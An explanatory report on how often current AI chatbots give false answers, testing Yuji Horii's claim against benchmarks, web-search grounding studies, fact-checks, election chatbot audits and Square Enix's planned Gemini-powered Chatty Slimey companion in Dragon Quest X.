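| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For each correct answer lost, the check removed about two to four false ones. The check can't catch an error that the model repeats. If the link between Horii and Nintendo were strong enough for a model to give the same false answer both times, it would pass.

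#### Declining in a current model

It is easier to find out how often commercial models decline to answer than how they learned to do so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training after pretraining only in general terms, as an effort to fit the model's behaviour to the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Readers therefore cannot tell from it how much any particular kind of training reduced false answers.

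The card does use a score that penalises guessing. On AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics, Anthropic subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and counted declining as 0. This is the scoring formula with t set to 0.5. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would have ranked higher than Mythos 5 on accuracy alone, because it declined less often.

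### Objections to the argument

Some researchers hold that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Kalai's own theorem, which sets a minimum error rate, seems to support them, but according to the paper that minimum applies only to calibrated base models. A program that answered only from a stored list and a calculator, and declined everything else, would never hallucinate, though few people would want to use it. In other theoretical work that the paper cites, researchers found that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Declining can therefore get rid of false answers, but it probably makes a model less useful.

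OpenAI rejects the objection that guessing will stop mattering because models will soon know, or be able to look up, nearly everything. It says some questions have no discoverable answer, however large the model is and however well it searches. A test that counts only correct answers would still reward guessing at those questions.

One group of critics also doubted that a single model could follow many different thresholds, arguing that its limited capacity would force it to specialise in one attitude to risk. The Qwen experiment is good but limited evidence against this, since even a small model learned to vary its behaviour, though it did not meet the strictest target.

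It is harder to show that test scores cause companies to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues show that checking for agreement lowered plain accuracy in all four models but improved the score once the questions stated how wrong answers would count. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject a useful check, but the experiment does not show that any company has done so. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy on that test was evidently not its only consideration.

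Telling a model the penalty does not make it cautious enough either. The four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the agreement check, all of them scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

The researchers concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. Horii presumably doesn't tell the chatbot to answer only if it is 90% sure, so the company has to choose how cautious it should be. A stricter threshold would give him fewer false answers but more refusals, and his remark was only about false answers.

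## What changes when the AI searches the web before answering

A chatbot that can search the web can look up who employs Horii instead of guessing or declining to answer. Researchers use the term *grounding* for giving a model text or data to answer from, such as search results or the state of a game. Grounding could explain part of what Horii noticed, since it can reduce false answers without adding refusals.

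### One question, step by step

When someone asks a chatbot, "Who does Yuji Horii work for?", the model either starts to answer or writes a search request, which the software around it carries out. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, suggests that this choice probably depends on how uncertain the model is and whether the question seems to need recent information.

To search, the model first writes a query. The query "Yuji Horii employer" doesn't assume an answer, while "Yuji Horii Nintendo job" would mostly bring up pages that mention Nintendo. The search engine returns a list of pages, and the system places text from some of them alongside the question. The model then predicts an answer from all of this text, usually adding links to the pages.

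The model still predicts likely text, but it no longer has to rely on memory for the name "Armor Project". If the search finds a page that names Armor Project as Horii's company, the model can copy the name, even if it is rare on the web.

Searching the web works especially well for people like Horii. Many pages describe his career, and most presumably state his job correctly, so a page that wrongly called him a Nintendo designer would be outnumbered. A private person may be described on only one page, or may share a name with someone better known.

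Search also helps with facts that models store poorly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, includes search questions about little-known subjects and questions that require several facts in sequence. A question of the second kind could be "What is the home island of the man whose company co-owns Dragon Quest with Square Enix?" A model without search would have to recall the company, the man and the island from memory.

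### The same models with and without search

Kale gave four models the same 783 factual questions twice, once without web search and once with up to two searches allowed. All the facts were older than the end of the models' training data, so the models could have learned them. The table gives accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
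| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |

The smaller models gained the most, and GPT-5-mini with search did better than the full GPT-5 without it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) also found that search results helped weaker models more than strong ones when the task was to detect and correct false statements. Even with search, though, some weaker models did worse than the best models without it.

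Searching can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of Kale's questions. From memory, it had got 438 of these wrong and 243 right. After searching, it corrected 295 of the wrong answers (about two-thirds) but gave wrong answers to 33 of the questions it had got right (about one in seven). This was still a large net gain of 262 correct answers.

If Horii's chatbot answered from memory when it called him a Nintendo employee and now searches the web, that change alone could have removed many of the errors he used to see. Without search results, the model might still invent just as much as before. Kale ran these tests between 15 and 20 August 2026, days before Horii's remark appeared in English. But GPT-5 was already a year old by then, and newer models may do better with or without search.

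### Where a search can fail

Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training data ended, such as who currently runs a company. Even with search, the four models got 60.8% to 71.4% of them right.

The models skipped the search on between 6% and 12.5% of these questions, and got every one of those wrong. A familiar name might make this more likely, if the signals that switch off a model's refusal to answer also lead it to treat a search as unnecessary. A chatbot with web access could then skip the search and wrongly call Horii a Nintendo employee.

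When the models searched and still got the answer wrong, it was usually because they hadn't found a good page. Two annotators sorted a sample of these failures by cause. For GPT-5-mini, 44.6% came from a badly written query, another 44.6% from outdated or inadequate pages, and only 10.8% from misusing a page that contained the answer. The two Claude models had a similar split.

The answers were fairly easy to find. Kale built a simple program that ran a Google search for each question and gave the model a summary of the top two results. With this help, the same four models got 85.3% to 90.9% right. Much of the chatbots' weakness evidently came from how they searched, though the test compared whole systems and so does not show that Google's search engine was better.

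#### Trusting a false page

In March 2026 someone posted a video of a large fire near Glasgow Central Station with a caption saying it was in Tel Aviv. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told users the video showed firefighters in Tel Aviv. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact described the error in *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026).

Grok took Tel Aviv from the caption, repeating someone else's falsehood. Horii's remark, at least in its English wording, is about AI inventing falsehoods itself. Web search could reduce invention, but it also exposes a model to more false sources, including ones written after its training ended, so a larger share of the remaining errors could come from copying.

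#### Misusing a true page

Google Lens, a tool for searching by picture, shows AI-written summaries above some of its results. After an attack on a train in Huntingdon in 2025, one of these summaries described an AI-generated image of an injured man as a "still from a BBC news report". The summary linked to a BBC article about the attack, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025). The attack and the article were real, but there was no evidence that the picture came from the BBC.

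This counts as making something up, and the link would have made it more convincing. Google had blamed earlier errors in these summaries on the visual search results, according to a fact check in the Northern Times. Those results may explain how the wrong material reached the summary, but finding a related article does not justify claiming that the picture came from it.

#### Before anyone has checked

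When a false claim is new, a search may find only pages that spread it. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims then circulating online, on subjects including wars and royal family disputes. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published articles on the claims.

Before the correction was published, the models may have had nothing reliable to find. Later failures need another explanation. Perhaps the chatbot didn't search, missed the correction, or gave more weight to the false pages.

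Full Fact published this analysis on 28 August, three days after GamesRadar+ reported Horii's remark. The analysis is compatible with the remark if Horii meant only that AI seldom invents things, because other people had invented these claims first. If he used *uso* in its wider sense of anything untrue, the analysis is evidence against him, at least for rumours in the news. Because Full Fact deliberately concentrated on false claims, the analysis cannot show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong.

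### Answers that change from day to day

In October 2026 Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, a project to test chatbots independently of the companies that make them. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. They were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists in covering what appears to be the same report.

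The charity judged factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on democratic questions. It found that models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive topics. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the UK as though it applied in all four nations.

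A model that searches the web can give a wrong answer without inventing anything. An accurate page about the rules in England can still give someone in Scotland the wrong answer. Horii could have the same problem if he asked about a Japanese rule that varies by prefecture, and he probably wouldn't notice unless he already knew the rule.

A chatbot that searches the web can get a question wrong one day and right the next. The search may return different pages, or someone may have corrected a page. Even the same pages can lead to different answers, because the model's word choice is partly random. The company may also have replaced the model or changed its instructions. So two people who ask the same question a day apart could form opposite impressions of the chatbot.

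### Questions about the news

The best-known study of chatbots and news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is now more than a year old. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

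That figure covers much more than hallucinations. It includes serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attribution, which affected 31% of the answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%, and these included outdated information as well as invented details. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU (2025).

The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone. The EBU warned against directly comparing the results from all 22 broadcasters with that first study, but the BBC's own results improved somewhat between the two rounds. This supports Horii's sense that AI answers were getting better, though errors remained common in late 2025.

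The EBU and BBC do not appear to have published a follow-up by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes the closest equivalent, an audit of six commercial chatbots answering questions about emerging news. The researchers found that accuracy differed substantially between regions, that the chatbots relied on distinct sets of sources, and that accuracy was fragile when the user's prompt was imperfect. A question that wrongly assumes Nintendo employs Horii would be one such prompt, and it could influence the search as well as the answer.

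### Why the tests with voters' questions disagree

Before the November 2026 US midterms, several groups tested chatbots on questions from voters. The error rates reported in the news ranged from 5.1% to almost 40%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage. The original studies explain much of the difference.

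Researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put popular Google search questions to seven AI services, and its founder reported the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). By late October, they had collected 151,872 answers containing about 1.6 million citations, or roughly ten per answer, so the chatbots were plainly drawing on web pages. Three-quarters of the clear errors came from Claude and Copilot. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, in one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic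 disputed parts of the findings reported by the broadcaster NPR.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a harder task, in which *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county. In 48% of more than 3,000 guides, the chatbot failed to say which congressional district the address was in. When it did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the results under a line calling 48% an error rate, but those guides had left the district out.

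The most favorable result came from *AI and Elections*, published by the States United Democracy Center in August 2026. *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common questions about topics such as voter registration and election dates. In the first round, in late 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. In the second, in early 2026, neither gave a verifiably false answer.

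| Test | What the rate counts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center, second round | Responses to common voter questions with a verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Gardner | Answers to all election questions with at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner | Answers on how and when to vote that were outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Wrong districts, among guides that named one | 22% |

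A state's election date is on thousands of pages, but finding the right district for a particular address may require a map or a lookup tool. Results also depend on which chatbots are tested and how often they decline to answer. States United did not test the two chatbots that made most of the clear errors in Gardner's study. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts in the *Post*'s test because they usually named none. An answer can also pass a test of factual errors while leaving out something the voter needs, as States United found even in its second round.

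The errors in the *Post*'s examples can have different causes. Claude named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the US Senate candidates for an address in Wyoming, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Unless Claude copied the mistake from a page, it made up their link to the Senate race, much as an AI once wrongly said that Horii worked for a company whose consoles run his games. Google AI Mode, apparently using outdated information, told a Maryland voter that Steny Hoyer was facing a challenger, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

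In Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT copied the wrong district from a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and has since corrected the page. A voter who opened the cited page could have caught the mistake if ChatGPT had invented the district, but would instead have found the same wrong district there.

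## How Dragon Quest X's Chatty Slimey answers players

Chatty Slimey can answer from the state of a player's own game, which no web search would find. A player who asks it what is in their bag may therefore judge its reliability very differently from one who asks it about the news. But few people outside the companies have been able to ask it anything yet.

### Announced in March, still missing in August

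Square Enix and Google Cloud, Google's business computing division, presented Slimey to the press in March 2026. Pineda's *Dragon Quest X Game to Add AI Companion Character* dates the briefing to a Wednesday, while Video Games Chronicle's *Square Enix has partnered with Google to put an AI chat bot* dates it to the weekend. Wednesday seems more likely, since Pineda lists three Japanese reports as sources and the other article relies on one of them. Players could apply until 30 March for a closed beta, a test limited to selected people. In April, Automaton reported that a beta version had already been tested. Particle.news' *Dragon Quest Tests Gemini-Powered Chatty Slimey Companion in Beta*, an aggregator's summary, dates the start of the trial to late April.

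Reports also disagree about whether Slimey has launched, which matters more. GamesRadar+ wrote on 25 August that the game's latest expansion included Slimey, but this was almost certainly wrong. The expansion was due on 25 June, according to Famitsu's *【ドラクエ10】最新情報。冒険の舞台はユーマグラム* (2026), yet on 29 July Christian (2026), in *KI wird von Fans kritisch beäugt, aber Dragon Quest setzt trotzdem weiter*, still described Slimey as coming soon. On 2 August, Famitsu's *『ドラクエ10 オンライン』メインストーリーはバージョン8.4で完結予定* (2026) reported an update from the game's official anniversary programme. The developers were still meeting with the other parties involved about Slimey and said a release in the near future would be difficult. They were aiming for some time in the Version 8 period, which began with the June expansion.

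According to the same programme, updates would come every 15 to 17 weeks and the main story would end with version 8.4. Counting from 25 June, that version would arrive between mid-August and mid-October 2027, and Slimey could appear that late and still meet its target. No report of a launch since August has turned up.

When Famitsu asked Horii about Slimey, probably only developers and testers had used it. He may well have tried it himself, but the public had no record of its answers to check his remark against.

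### From a question to a reply

Players will be able to type to Slimey or speak to it through Gemini Live, Google's real-time voice conversation system. According to Automaton, Slimey's advice on what to do next or which equipment to use will draw on information including the player's progress, screenshots and inventory. Slimey will also start conversations. The Japanese newspaper Sankei, as quoted by Video Games Chronicle, said it may speak up when the player defeats a powerful enemy or finds a rare item. ScreenHub's *Dragon Quest creator hopes players treat in-game AI companions as ‘friends’* adds that it will comment on a change of outfit.

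The news reports do not explain how Slimey produces its replies, but most products of this kind work in much the same way. Suppose a player asks which sword to equip. The game's software would attach the character's level, quest progress and list of items to the question, perhaps with a screenshot. It would also add instructions the player doesn't see, such as to answer briefly and talk like a friendly slime. Gemini would then predict a reply from this, and the game would display it or turn it into speech. When Slimey speaks first, the software would send a description of what has just happened in the game instead of a question.

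Visitors to Gemini Quest, a Dragon Quest promotion in Tokyo that summer, could see instructions like these. They chose a spell on a web page and took a photograph in the Gemini app, which turned it into a picture of them casting the spell. Famitsu's *『ドラクエ』×Google生成AI“Gemini”のリアルイベント“ジェミニクエスト”で魔法使い気分が味わえる！* (2026) describes the result of choosing a spell with unpredictable effects. The reporter looked through the extremely long prompt that came with it and worked out that the result was apparently Magic Burst, one of the series' most powerful spells. Gemini had also changed the reporter's pose. Invention is fine in a picture like that, but a player who asks which sword to use needs an answer that names a sword in the game.

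### Questions about the player's own game

If a player asks whether they have any medicinal herbs left, Gemini can copy the answer from the inventory, as a chatbot with web search can copy a fact from a page. Slimey should make the fewest errors on questions like this.

Slimey could still be wrong if the data were old or incomplete. If the game sent the inventory before the player sold the herbs, an answer that matched it would be out of date. If the inventory left out items in storage, Slimey might tell a player to buy a shield they already owned. Screenshots are riskier than lists because the model has to identify the items, and two suits of armour may differ only in a small detail. The model could also miscopy a long list.

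Square Enix's servers record what each player owns, so the game could check that any sword Slimey recommends is in the player's bag before showing the reply. The chatbot that invented a job for Horii had no such check available. It is unknown whether the game does this, but players can check their own bags in a few seconds.

### Questions about Dragon Quest X in general

To choose the best sword for a particular boss, Slimey needs both the player's inventory and the boss's weaknesses, which are the same for every player. Square Enix could give Slimey a searchable copy of the game's data on monsters, items and quests. If the company has not done so, Gemini would have to rely on its training data or a web search.

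Relying on memory would expose Slimey to the overshadowing that may have produced the Nintendo answer. Dragon Quest games share many monsters, spells and items, but the details change from game to game. Dragon Quest X is sold only in Japan, so people have probably written much less about it worldwide than about the best-known games in the series. A model asked how a spell works in Dragon Quest X might describe how it works in a better-known game. The name could also cause confusion, because in 2022 Square Enix released Dragon Quest X Offline, a separate single-player version. Slimey could give plausible advice from a guide to the offline game that doesn't apply to the online one.

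The online game also keeps changing. The June expansion takes players to a new world called Yumagram. If Gemini's training data ended before anyone described Yumagram's towns, the model could only guess or decline to answer questions about them, unless it had access to the game's data or the web. Later updates could make other answers out of date, for instance by changing a weapon's strength.

A web search would help with new places but could bring in errors from the pages it found. For example, Video Games Chronicle's article on Slimey lists the game as a 2012 release for PC and PS4, but according to Pineda, it came out for Nintendo's Wii in 2012, PC in 2013 and PS4 in 2017.

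Square Enix is aiming Slimey at the people least able to spot such mistakes. Takashi Anzai, the game's head of development, told Sankei that new players "won't feel lonely wondering where to start playing". If Slimey named the wrong region for a monster, a veteran would know at once, but a beginner would go there to look for it. The beginner would discover the mistake on arrival, after losing perhaps half an hour, whereas many false answers about the world outside the game are never discovered.

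### Talk about anything else

Horii wants players to be able to discuss their worries with Slimey and talk about subjects unrelated to the game. The player's inventory and a database of monsters wouldn't help with these conversations. Gemini would have to answer from what it learned in training, or from the web if Slimey can search it, and could make the same errors as other chatbots. For example, if someone asked who employs Yuji Horii, Slimey could wrongly say Nintendo, and the game data wouldn't prevent the error.

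Many such conversations, like the consultations Horii praised at G-Star, would contain few factual claims. But a player who wants sympathy after a bad day at work might then ask whether a sleeping pill is safe to take with alcohol, and a made-up answer could harm them.

Slimey's character is another complication. If Slimey claims to have spent the morning napping in a cave, the player knows that is fiction. Slimey would answer the question about the sleeping pill in the same cheerful voice, but the player would need that answer to be true.

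If players mostly ask about their own equipment and quests, Slimey might rarely make things up even if Gemini often does on other subjects. That would mean the design succeeded, but it would give little support to Horii's claim that it doesn't matter what he asks.

### Safeguards and error rates

No page found from Square Enix or Google describes Slimey's safeguards, its warnings to players, or how often it gave false answers in the beta. A general Google Cloud page for games companies promotes its AI's ability to handle images, video and sound as well as words, but doesn't show how often Slimey would misread a screenshot. The companies may have measured its errors privately, and may publish something nearer the launch.

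Chatbots in other games have mostly caused trouble by producing offensive content. Video Games Chronicle reports that a Darth Vader chatbot in Fortnite swore and used slurs, and that players manipulated the AI characters in Where Winds Meet, another online game, into obscene exchanges. Developers can reduce this by filtering out offensive language, but such a filter wouldn't catch a polite reply that gives the player wrong directions.

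To find out how often Slimey makes things up, Square Enix would have to check a sample of its answers. This would be fairly easy for answers about the game, since the company has the correct data, and much harder for everything else. A single error rate would hide differences between subjects, so it would be most useful to have separate rates for questions about inventory, the wider game and the outside world.

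### Why Horii wanted a companion

Horii explained his reasons in April 2026 at Google Cloud Next, a conference in Las Vegas. He said he wanted the townspeople in the first Dragon Quest to sound as much like real people as possible, and that AI could now make characters feel even more human. But he thought "simply replacing townspeople with AI wouldn't be fun", according to Automaton. He preferred a companion who would travel with the player, and described AI as "not just a convenient tool, but a friend to each individual player".

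Keeping the townspeople as they are helps accuracy in a way Horii did not mention. Townspeople in a Dragon Quest game give the player clues about where to go. A writer fitted those clues to the game, so they remain correct even if Slimey gets something wrong.

He also thinks a game character will make AI easier to approach. He said people can feel embarrassed about treating an ordinary chatbot as a friend and may find it easier to talk to a character. He made the same argument about lowering the barrier in August. He hopes that Slimey will teach beginners how to play, that players will still think of it as a friend after they leave the game, and that similar companions will appear in other series. Bringing in people who are new to AI also makes accuracy more important, because they may not know that a fluent, friendly answer can be made up.

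Horii has been interested in computer-controlled companions for decades. In Dragon Quest IV, one such companion, the priest Kiryl, became notorious for casting a death spell at bosses who were immune to it. At the March briefing, according to Pineda, Horii again imagined using AI for characters who help players in fights.

Square Enix had already tried language software on one of Yuji Horii's games. In April 2023 it released a free version of *The Portopia Serial Murder Case* in which players typed orders to a detective's assistant in their own words, and the software tried to match them to actions the game allowed. The company had also developed a feature that wrote new replies when no prepared one fitted, but left it out of the release, saying the AI might still generate unethical replies. User reviews on the games store Steam were very negative, and many players complained that the assistant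 failed to understand simple instructions. With only prepared replies, the assistant could not invent facts, but it often had nothing useful to say. Slimey will be able to write its own replies, which the assistant in the 2023 release could not do.

The short mystery game that Horii made with Claude carries less risk than Slimey, because he can read and correct an AI-written script before anyone plays, whereas nobody at Square Enix can read each of Slimey's replies before the player does.

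Google supplies Gemini for Dragon Quest and also organised the Gemini Quest event, which ran from 30 July to 9 August, according to ケータイ Watch's *40周年の“ドラクエ”がGeminiとコラボ、リアルイベント「ジェミニクエスト」開催* (2026). Horii's series therefore had a business tie to an AI company when he praised AI in August, though he had praised ChatGPT before the partnership became public.

### What players object to

GamesRadar+ says fans were disappointed to hear that Slimey would run on a Gemini chatbot. The public could not yet use it, so most fans were probably reacting to the idea.

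PC Gamer's *That Dragon Quest MMO still isn't coming to the west* calls Slimey "an even bleaker facsimile of real human interaction" than the brief encounters players already have with strangers. Anzai sees Slimey as a companion for people who might otherwise feel lonely, but a critic may think it gives them a reason not to talk to one another. In one online discussion, a commenter called Slimey a tacky gimmick but, citing the environmental impact, said it would be more acceptable if the model ran on the player's own machine. Another replied that data centres are probably more efficient. Particle.news also mentions privacy concerns in early coverage of Slimey, which will examine screenshots and listen to players' voices.

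None of these complaints is about false answers, so they aren't evidence against Horii's remark. A player who wants to meet other people in Dragon Quest X would object even to a Slimey that never made a mistake. Players may complain about accuracy once they can ask Slimey for directions, and Square Enix could check those complaints against the game, which it can't do with the current ones.

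## How often current models make things up

Square Enix has not published an error rate for Chatty Slimey, but outside testers have published rates for several of Google's Gemini models. In November 2026 a news report gave one of the latest, Gemini 4 Carbon, a hallucination rate of 4.2%. The figure probably belongs to a different model, and it doesn't mean that 4.2% of the answers are false, although it sounds close to Horii's "hardly ever".

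### A test of expert knowledge

The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, the test on which Anthropic reported a score for Mythos 5.1. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released the test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program wrote them from authoritative sources. Each is meant to be so hard that only an expert would know its one short answer. One asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

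The models answer without a web search. The testers first tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human markers more closely than the other models they tried did. On the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as declining.

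Call the number of correct answers c, partly correct answers p, incorrect answers i, and questions the model declined a. The test then gives two main scores:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Anthropic's 0.57 for Mythos 5.1 was a net score that had not been multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered falsely, out of those it didn't answer correctly.

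### What 4.2% would mean

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that the model hallucinated at 4.2% "on factual questions", without explaining what the percentage was a share of. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions right and gives no partly correct answers:

| What the 4.2% is a share of | Right | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 500 | 42 | 458 |
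| Questions not answered correctly | 500 | 21 | 479 |

Artificial Analysis uses the second definition. A model with this rate would therefore give half as many false answers as most readers would assume, but would leave nearly half the questions unanswered.

The model's name is a bigger problem. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company's results page for the current version of the test, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Voss probably attached Argon's score to Carbon, although Artificial Analysis could also have revised its results after the article came out. A mix-up of definitions is less likely, because Carbon's published scores imply that it gave false answers to between 4.3% and 4.8% of all questions, which is close to 4.2% but doesn't match even after allowing for rounding.

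Voss does seem to have mixed up the definitions for another model, Grok 4.2, which the article describes as hallucinating on roughly 22% of the questions. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page lists 22% for one version of that model, but as a share of the questions it did not get right.

### False answers per 1,000 questions

The published scores are enough to work out roughly what each model did with 1,000 questions. The last column leaves out the questions a model declined or got partly right, and so comes closest to what a user would notice:

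| Model | Right | False | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 160 | 220 | 620 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 360 | 310 | 330 | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 390 | 495 | 115 | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 535 | 405 | 60 | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% | 24% |
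| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 585 | 45 | 370 | 11% | 7% |

The first three rows come from Jackson and colleagues, and the fourth from the scores in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The 2026 models were tested on a different set of questions, because Artificial Analysis had removed those that most models could already answer. This lowered most scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table shows.

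Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku each give about 220 false answers per 1,000 questions, but Fable gives more than four times as many correct ones. Fable's hallucination rate is still more than twice Haiku's, because the rate is calculated only over questions the model doesn't answer correctly. Fable has fewer of these, and it guesses at most of them. Someone choosing between the two by hallucination rate alone would pick Haiku and get more false answers than correct ones.

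On another earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first, with a lower hallucination rate of 1%. A model of that size can't have stored much expert knowledge, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question. The net score also rewards declining to answer. In 2025 a program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36 models, because only three had given more correct answers than incorrect ones.

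The results for the two Gemini models in the table support the word "anymore" in Horii's sentence. Between late 2025 and late 2026, false answers fell from about 405 to 45 per 1,000, while correct answers rose slightly. Most of the change came from the newer model declining to answer, which Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever did. So the model Square Enix uses for Slimey will matter a great deal when a player asks about something the game data doesn't cover.

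Horii almost certainly wasn't describing Carbon, though, since Google still hadn't released it in mid-November. The earlier page that lists Grok 4.2 is probably a better guide to the models he could use in August. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on that page, at 57%. It was not among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates (17%, 22% and 25%), so its rate must have been at least 25%, or about 108 false answers per 1,000 questions. At least one in seven of the answers it gave would therefore have been false, which is more often than "hardly ever".

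But Horii probably doesn't ask his chatbot questions as hard as the one about coal coke. Models in the test also can't search the web, which would prevent many errors, but they are instructed to decline to answer when unsure, an instruction Horii presumably doesn't give. These two differences have opposite effects on the error rate, and the difficulty of the questions probably matters more than either.

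Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, so models could also do well by having seen them before. It found almost no sign of this. Across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

Companies now have a reason to care about the result, because it affects how their models rank. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, says that accuracy on the test makes up 10% of its overall ranking of models and the hallucination rate 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and few wrong, a false answer therefore lowers the score about as much as a correct answer raises it. This is close to the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues wanted well-known tests to adopt.

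### Easier questions

Google DeepMind's test, Humanity's First Exam, measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The best score was 92.4%, for a rival company's model, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

The best model got about one easy question in thirteen wrong at least once. Counting a question as failed after a single wrong answer is a stricter standard than Horii's. If a tester asked each question ten times and the errors fell at random, a model that was wrong in only 0.8% of its answers would get about this score. Someone who asked each question once would rarely see it fail and could fairly say it hardly ever got anything wrong. Some of the failures may be slips in arithmetic or logic, which most people would not call making things up.

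Martin Monperrus, a researcher, has also tested models on a subject he knows well, but more systematically than Horii did. He asked a series of models about himself and counted the false statements in each reply. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false statements in February 2026, and neither did three older or smaller models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in April 2025. GPT-5.1, which was newer than those three, made two. One Qwen model answered that no widely recognised figure had his name. He accepted this as true but counted it as a different kind of failure, since he had asked for a biography.

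He apparently took only one reply from each model, so a second attempt could have changed the order. Still, the list casts doubt on the idea that a newer model is always safer for questions about people. In the same month, one company's chatbot could have given Horii the Nintendo answer while another company's described his career correctly.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compared older and newer models from the same families on how honestly their behaviour reflects the limits of their knowledge. All four newer models scored higher, by 0.052 on average. GPT-5.4-mini improved most, scoring 0.093 higher than GPT-4o-mini.

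Four pairs are too few to prove a general trend. If newer models were no better or worse on average, each pair would be like a coin toss, and all four would change in the same direction 12.5% of the time. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%. The researchers planned to compare eight pairs, but DeepSeek-V3 was no longer available from its provider, GPT-5.5 did not return usable responses reliably enough, and they could not switch off reasoning in the newer models of two Gemini pairs.

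### Known weaknesses, tested again

In a larger comparison over time, Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford University picked 50 widely cited quirks of language models that researchers described between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. One prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which even strong models used to get wrong. The Russian magazine TechInsider reported the results in November 2026, in an article by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

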